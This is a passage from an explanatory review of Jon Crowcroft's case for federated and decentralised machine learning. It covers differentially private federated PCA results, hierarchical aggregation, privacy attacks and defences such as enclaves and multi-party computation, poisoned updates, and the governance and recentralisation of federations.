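Grammenos and colleagues tested the private version on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and a set of chemical measurements of wines. They set *r* = 6, *ε* = *δ* = 0.1 and a block size of 25 records, and plotted the data along the first two components. The plots resembled those from ordinary principal component analysis, and in most cases looked better than those from MOD-SuLQ, an earlier private method that needs all the data in one place.

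These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's own formula. The paper gives a minimum batch size, the fewest records for which a chosen amount of noise *ω*₀ is enough. The printed formula has one factor inverted, and in the 20-feature example it would allow batches of less than one record. Rearranging the noise formula gives the correct minimum, which is about 170,000/*ω*₀ for the digit images. Even with noise of 1 per entry, as large as the largest possible eigenvalue, a batch would therefore need about 170,000 images. A block of 25 images needs noise of about 6,800 per entry. The algorithm applies the minimum only to a device's first batch, but the noise for every later block still depends on that block's size.

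MOD-SuLQ's formula gives noise of only about 4 per entry for all 10,000 images together, so MOD-SuLQ should have produced much better plots than the federated method. Even noise of 4 would obscure the digits, though, if the images had a length of at most 1. A reviewer asked why the federated method did better. A comment in the test script predicts the opposite, that the federated method "should be a bit worse, but not by much".

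The published code suggests two possible explanations. First, the script behind the plots, *test_fpca_mask_mnist_wine.m* (Grammenos, 2020), loads the data and passes them to the algorithm without scaling them. If nothing else scales them and the pixel values run from 0 to 255, a typical image has a length in the thousands, and noise meant for a length of 1 would barely show and give little privacy. Second, *fpca_stream_mod_sulq.m* (Grammenos, 2020) sets the noise from a separate count rather than the number of records in the block. If that count is the full 10,000, the noise is 17 per entry, 400 times less than a block of 25 needs. Either way, the plots are weak evidence that the method is accurate at the stated level of privacy.

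The evidence is better for the method without privacy noise. In comparisons that left the noise out, on synthetic and real data, the method was about as accurate as other low-memory algorithms, or more accurate, and nearly as fast as the fastest. Adding noise affects speed as well as accuracy, because the work per block then grows with the square of the number of features.

For the federated test, the researchers arranged simulated devices in a tree on one 16-core workstation and processed up to 3.2 million records. As they added devices, local computation took less time and merging took more. They calculated the reported times on the assumption that a processor is free for every part of the problem and that messages arrive instantly. They did not use real phones or home connections, where batteries run down and devices drop out halfway through. They also did not measure the accuracy of the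 result after merging noisy summaries from many devices, the case that matters most for Crowcroft's argument.

### From one aggregator to a hierarchy

In the abstract of his 2023 keynote, *Some Challenges of Scaling Federated Learning*, Crowcroft uses the energy and water use of every UK household as his example. He puts the number of sources at 35 million and writes that "central model aggregation will not work" at this scale. In his slides from the same year, *Scaling the Federated Edge*, he proposes "self organising hierarchies of aggregation" and cites the Federated PCA paper as an example of sharing model parameters.

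Crowcroft doesn't say how many devices each aggregator should serve. If it is 1,000, 35 million homes need 35,000 aggregators at the lowest level. Those report to 35 more, which report to one at the top. In federated averaging, each aggregator passes on one weighted average and the number of readings it is based on, so the message stays about the same size at every level and the final result is the same as with a single aggregator.

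Whether a single aggregator would fail depends on the size of the model. A summary with 20 features and six directions is about 500 bytes. All 35 million summaries come to less than 18 GB, which a server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can receive in 14 seconds. A neural network with 10 million parameters is about 40 MB, and receiving 35 million copies over the same connection would take 13 days. In the hierarchy, an aggregator with that connection would need 32 seconds to receive its 1,000 copies. A home computer on a 100-megabit-per-second line would need almost an hour, so the lowest aggregators would have to be well connected or serve fewer homes.

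Federated averaging can also reduce the load by using only a sample of the devices in each round, and Crowcroft's slides suggest sending only some of the parameters or updating only some of the time. He warns that the data may come from several different distributions, so he suggests also using the hierarchy to group similar devices into clusters. Homes with electric heating could then train a different model from homes with gas, instead of both being averaged into one national model.

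*Totoro+* (Ching, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the federated systems of Google, Meta, Apple and others commonly have a single coordinator, which assigns tasks to as many aggregators as the workload requires. By Crowcroft's definition these systems are still centralised, because one company owns and manages each of them. His scaling argument is therefore a good reason to have many aggregators, but not many owners.

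Totoro+ goes further and removes the permanent coordinator. Any machine in its peer-to-peer network can coordinate, aggregate or train, and each application gets its own tree of machines. The number of hops a message needs grows with the logarithm of the network's size. With the usual settings of Pastry, the routing software Totoro+ builds on, that would be about six or seven hops among 35 million machines. Totoro+ also handles the failure near the root that worried the NeurIPS reviewer. Machines below a failed one look for a new parent, and the machine at the top copies its state to several neighbours in every round so that one of them can take over if it fails.

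Ching and colleagues tested the system on 500 rented Amazon servers, where it shortened total training time by a factor of 1.2 to 14 compared with existing systems. It is designed for many applications that train at once and would otherwise compete for the same server, so a single national energy model might gain less. It runs mostly on servers, gateways and routers that store the raw data and belong to various network providers, rather than on the phones and home computers that Crowcroft has in mind.

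## What federation leaves unsolved: leaks, attackers and governance

A federation's aggregators receive updates that depend on people's data, no matter how many aggregators there are. In March 2021 Crowcroft wrote on a slide that federation "doesn't guarantee privacy" but helps, and that it would "still need enclaves etc". Three months earlier, he and his colleagues had written in the manifesto that data could leak in two ways, because an outsider might learn who belongs to a dataset, or might intercept intermediate results and recover recent training data.

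### What an update can reveal

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, knowing that the hospital used someone's record reveals that person's diagnosis. A model usually makes smaller errors on records it trained on, so an attacker who already has a copy of the record can run it through the model and check whether the error is unusually small. An attacker who can read the updates has another clue, because a record the model has already learned changes the parameters very little.

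*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports tests of ordinary federated averaging on Texas100, a set of hospital records. An attacker who only watched correctly guessed whether a record was in the training data 62 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. An attacker who also sent manipulated updates was right 90% of the time. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, found that some defences cut the attacker's accuracy to between 50 and 55% with little effect on the model.

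Adding noise can also protect training records. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a challenge from the US standards agency NIST, with 116 genetic records from one participant. With weak noise (*ε* = 200), the better of two attacks found 31% of the records used in training, with at most 1% false alarms. With *ε* = 10, neither attack found any. The formal guarantee at *ε* = 10 still allows one record to make an output about 22,000 times more likely, so the noise protected people better than the guarantee requires, at least against those two attacks.

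Model inversion goes further and reconstructs what a record looked like. An attacker who sees a phone's update can sometimes do this with simple division. A neuron in a model's first layer multiplies the readings *x* by its weights and adds a number called the bias. If the phone takes one training step on one record, the update for the weights is proportional to *cx* and the update for the bias to *c*, where *c* measures how strongly the neuron affected the error. Suppose the readings are 0.3 and 0.8 and *c* is 0.5. The phone sends 0.15 and 0.40 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, and dividing the first two numbers by the third gives back 0.3 and 0.8.

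A phone normally combines a batch of records in one update, but a neuron that is active for only one of them still reveals that record. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can then work out what this record contributed to the other neurons and subtract it. This leaves some of those neurons with only one record each, so the attacker can recover those records too and repeat the process. Without tampering with the model, the attack recovered 94 to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from a single round. An earlier attack had recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even with control over the model.

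This attack needs a first layer in which every neuron receives every input, and a phone that takes only one step per round. Most image models start with a different kind of layer, and in federated averaging phones usually take several steps. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of attack, in which the attacker guesses the data, computes the update that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that update matches the real one. They conclude that reconstructing images this way "appears improbable" with modern models, even from an update based on one image. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which makes federated-learning software, but they strengthened the attack before testing it. They didn't test attacks that calculate the data directly, so their result doesn't contradict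 the earlier one.

Models for tables of numbers, such as sensor readings or patient records, often start with the vulnerable kind of layer, so a Swedish case is more worrying than the results for images suggest. Two healthcare providers had used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. IMY, Sweden's privacy regulator, examined whether this shared personal data between them. It concluded that one provider might be able to extract sensitive information from the other's model, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues add that Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that its users assess the risks properly.

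### Enclaves, split computation and encryption

Crowcroft's slides and the manifesto list three ways to hide the updates themselves. One is to run the aggregator inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor. Each phone checks a fingerprint of the enclave's code before sending anything, and the server's operator can't see inside the enclave.

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. Suppose two phones hold the numbers 12 and 30, and arithmetic wraps round at 100. The first phone splits 12 into 70 and 42, and the second splits 30 into 55 and 75. One server receives 70 and 55, which add up to 25. The other receives 42 and 75, which add up to 17. Adding the two sums gives 42, the correct total, although each server has seen only random-looking numbers.

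With fully homomorphic encryption, the phones encrypt their updates and the aggregator adds them up without decrypting them.

| Protection | Hides individual updates from | People must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The server's operator | The chip's design and its maker | A fairly small slowdown |
| Multi-party computation | Each of the computing parties | Enough of the parties not to collude | Many messages, which cause delay |
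| Homomorphic encryption | The aggregator | Whoever holds the decryption key | Heavy computation |

Crowcroft and colleagues write that enclaves are "frequently compromised" but have low enough overhead to be used anyway, as one of several layers of defence. They expect multi-party computation to scale better than homomorphic encryption, but that depends on the network. According to *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), homomorphic encryption may be preferable where communication is limited or expensive, as it can be on home connections. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) finds that an enclave leaves less work for the phones than multi-party computation does.

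In the slides for *Scaling the Federated Edge*, Crowcroft reserves the two cryptographic methods for "extreme cases". This may now be too cautious when the task is only to add up updates, since a 2026 research poster, *Research on Practical Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, describes encrypted aggregation as practical.

All three methods hide the inputs but leave the result visible. If 100 phones each take one step on one record, the sum of their updates equals the update from a batch of 100 records, which is small enough for the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi. The attacker could read the records without knowing which phone each came from, so a federation may need differential privacy as well.

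Crowcroft has also promoted enclaves as an alternative to decentralisation. In the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Silver Linings*, he suggested reducing "surveillance capitalism's worst excesses" by running cloud computations in enclaves or by replacing the central cloud with decentralised processing. *Future Safe Havens*, an undated set of his slides, is about moving sensitive data from private data centres to the public cloud for organisations such as the bank HSBC. He writes that the Databox takes the "opposite view", but he also combines the two approaches by keeping a backup of a personal store in a cloud enclave in case the owner's box fails or is stolen.

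A cloud service that uses enclaves is still centralised by the manifesto's definition. The provider can't read the data unless the enclave is breached, but it can still raise the price, change the terms or close the service.

### Poisoned updates

Hiding the updates doesn't stop people from sending false ones. Suppose ten devices each send a value for one parameter. Nine send 1, and an attacker sends 50. The mean is 5.9, and the attacker could make it any other number by sending a different value. The median, or middle value, is still 1. It stays at 1 as long as attackers are in a minority, but someone who registers ten fake devices against the nine honest ones controls the median too.

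The device that sent 50 may be honest. If the parameter reflects how much electricity a home uses at night, the device might belong to the only household with an electric car, and a model based on the median will suit that household badly. Crowcroft proposes grouping similar devices into clusters, which would give such homes their own model, and he also wants to use the clusters to detect false data. But fake devices that all send similar values would form a cluster too, so someone would still have to decide which clusters are genuine.

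Calculating a median also requires the separate values, which the privacy tools hide. If the aggregator receives only the total, 59, nobody can tell whether one device sent 50 or all ten sent 5.9. A filter could run inside an enclave, where the separate values are available. Multi-party computation could also find the median, but this takes much more computation than finding a sum.

Without a server, each device has to filter its neighbours' models itself. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces BALANCE, a method in which each device accepts a neighbour's model only if that model is close to its own in size and direction. Devices therefore have to show their models to their neighbours, and an honest device with unusual data may have its model rejected. Fang and colleagues also found that existing filters could produce high error rates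 even without an attacker, depending on how the devices combined the models.

It isn't clear how much damage poisoning would do in practice. Valadi and colleagues cite work by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which several well-known attacks did far less harm under realistic conditions.

Crowcroft also mentions a conflict between privacy and the ability to explain a model. He notes only "interesting trade-offs" in his slides, but a loan refusal could serve as an example. A bank could explain its model's decision by pointing to similar past customers and what happened to their loans. In a federation of banks, another bank may have those customers' records, and it won't show them.

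### Federated but not decentralised

Crowcroft said that "FL is not decentralised" in a January 2026 talk at KTH, a university in Stockholm, and had already made the point in his May 2025 slides, *a brief history of governance*. Besides combining the updates, someone has to choose the model, decide who takes part and end the training. Those decisions still have to be made when there is no aggregator. Crowcroft says that federated and decentralised learning both need coordination, "which is hard".

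Training without a central aggregator also creates a lot of traffic. If 1,000 devices all send their parameters to one another, a round takes 999,000 messages, compared with 2,000 when an aggregator collects the updates and sends out the result. In a blog post, *decentralized learning* (2023), Crowcroft proposed that clusters of devices elect a well-connected member as a "supernode", as the original Skype did. The supernodes would combine updates within their clusters and then coordinate with one another. Slow devices could send their updates late, and replicas would take over from supernodes that crash. Crowcroft wrote that "we have all the pieces" for such a system.

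*Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2025) describes Plexus, a system in which devices train a shared model without a central coordinator. Every device works out who takes part in each round by applying the same scrambling function to each device's identifier and the round number, sorting the results, and taking the first few. Devices that know the same members get the same list, so nobody has to assign the work. The device on the list with the fastest connection averages the updates and sends the result to the devices on the next list. In simulations of up to 1,000 devices, based on measurements of real phones, Plexus was about as accurate as ordinary federated learning and sent 16 to 292 times less data than older serverless methods.

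But the devices must agree on the model and the settings before training starts, which is much of the coordination that Crowcroft calls hard. Dhasade and colleagues also deliberately did not design for malicious devices. The function could select an attacker who overstated their bandwidth as the aggregator, and the attacker would then see the other devices' updates. Users' updates would go to a series of strangers instead of one known company. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Learning*, likewise conclude that removing the server removes some threats and introduces others.

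Nic Lane, a professor in Crowcroft's department, is much more optimistic about federated learning. In the abstract of a November 2024 talk, he wrote that "all roads lead to federated learning". He expects federated and decentralised methods to train the strongest language models in the relatively near future, and eventually to help achieve artificial general intelligence. His reason is that AI needs a growing supply of computing power and data. Lane has a commercial interest in federated learning as co-founder of Flower Labs, which develops one of its best-known platforms.

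Crowcroft and Lane could both be right, because a company could fulfil Lane's forecast by training a model across its own data centres, and Crowcroft would still call that centralised.

### Lessons from older federated systems

In his October 2025 talk, Crowcroft compared federated learning with four older systems that began fairly open and added checks later. E-mail servers, for example, used to accept a message regardless of who it claimed to be from. Now a standard called DKIM adds a signature that the receiving server can check against a key published by the sender's domain, and DMARC lets the domain's owner specify what should happen to mail that fails.

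The domain name system acquired certificate authorities, which vouch that a website belongs to the name it uses. A break-in at one of them, DigiNotar, showed how much depended on their honesty and security, and public logs of certificates now make forgeries easier to spot. In routing, networks announce which addresses they can reach, and they now have to check each other's announcements against what Crowcroft calls a "(somewhat) centralised database". Social networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky have added decentralised moderation rules and ways to verify users' identities.

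Crowcroft thinks federated learning is "potentially much harder" to govern because it is a general-purpose technology, so no simple, fixed design will suit every use. Another reason seems to be that older technical checks mostly establish who sent something or who is entitled to an address. A mail server, for example, can verify a signature without judging the message. But a real phone with a valid identity can still send a poisoned update, and checking the update properly would require the data that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

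Crowcroft's slides for the talk list possible remedies, several with question marks. They include reputations kept on distributed ledgers and help from language models or groups of AI agents. *Cortex-FL* (2026) describes a system in which agents find partners and arrange terms for organisations that want to train a model together. The system treats messages from other members as untrusted, and the owner must still approve participation and payments, either directly or through a policy.

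### The drift back to central control

The same slides warn that decentralised systems tend "to recentralize". In the manifesto, Crowcroft and colleagues give three kinds of cause: large systems are easier to scale with a centre, managers want control, and companies merge. Their examples include Bitcoin, where fairly few operators now do most of the mining. Even people who build their own platform depend on certificate authorities and large networks they don't control.

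In a January 2026 slide, Crowcroft added three imbalances that make governance harder. On power, he writes that the largest cloud companies are "larger than countries/regulators" and that their capture of regulation is "almost total", but he gives no figures. On expertise, he asks how lay people are supposed to understand the systems. Under motive, he writes that as AIs gain agency, even their owners will stop understanding them, but he doesn't explain on the slide how that loss of understanding relates to motive.

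In *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy* (2017), Troncoso, Isaakidis and colleagues reviewed 15 years of research and working systems, and their findings support much of this. They found that e-mail spam filtering relies in practice on central lists of known spammers, which Crowcroft's account leaves out. They call fake identities the "great unsolved problem" of open decentralised systems, because checking identities or charging for entry puts someone back in charge. They also warn that supernodes, which Crowcroft's own plan for decentralised learning depends on, can bring back central control, and that these machines observe more of the traffic and attract attackers.

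Troncoso and colleagues add that privacy makes misbehaviour harder to spot, because anonymous members can't easily earn or lose a reputation. In the KTH slides, Crowcroft calls trust in decentralised systems a "social construct" and recommends the eight rules of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation. One rule is that someone accountable to the members monitors their behaviour. Villagers sharing irrigation can see who takes too much water, but if a federation hides its members' updates, nobody can see who is sending bad ones.

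The review also found advantages of decentralisation. An attacker has to break into several independent authorities instead of one, and a decentralised system may be the only kind that survives a powerful opponent. Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, combines volunteers' machines with a small, closed group of servers that keeps the list of members. This suggests that a federation could have a central component for a narrow job, such as keeping the membership list, without giving it access to the updates.

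It would be hard to say how decentralised the result was. In 2024 Crowcroft asked how anyone can tell whether new federations are really re-decentralised, and Troncoso and colleagues had already found no coherent way to measure decentralisation. They also left open whether it is better to be vulnerable to some of many authorities or to a single central one.

Troncoso and colleagues disagree most clearly with Crowcroft about incentives. He ended his 2023 blog post by predicting that if researchers build decentralised learning, people "will come". Troncoso and colleagues argue that most people have neither the time nor the skill to run their own machines, and that systems without incentives will remain "mere proofs of concepts". In January 2026 Crowcroft proposed a trial with biodiversity crowdsensing, in which many people contribute observations of nature and there is no particular profit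 motive. The trial would provide data on how well the technology works, but it wouldn't show whether ordinary households would take part, because its participants would already care about wildlife.
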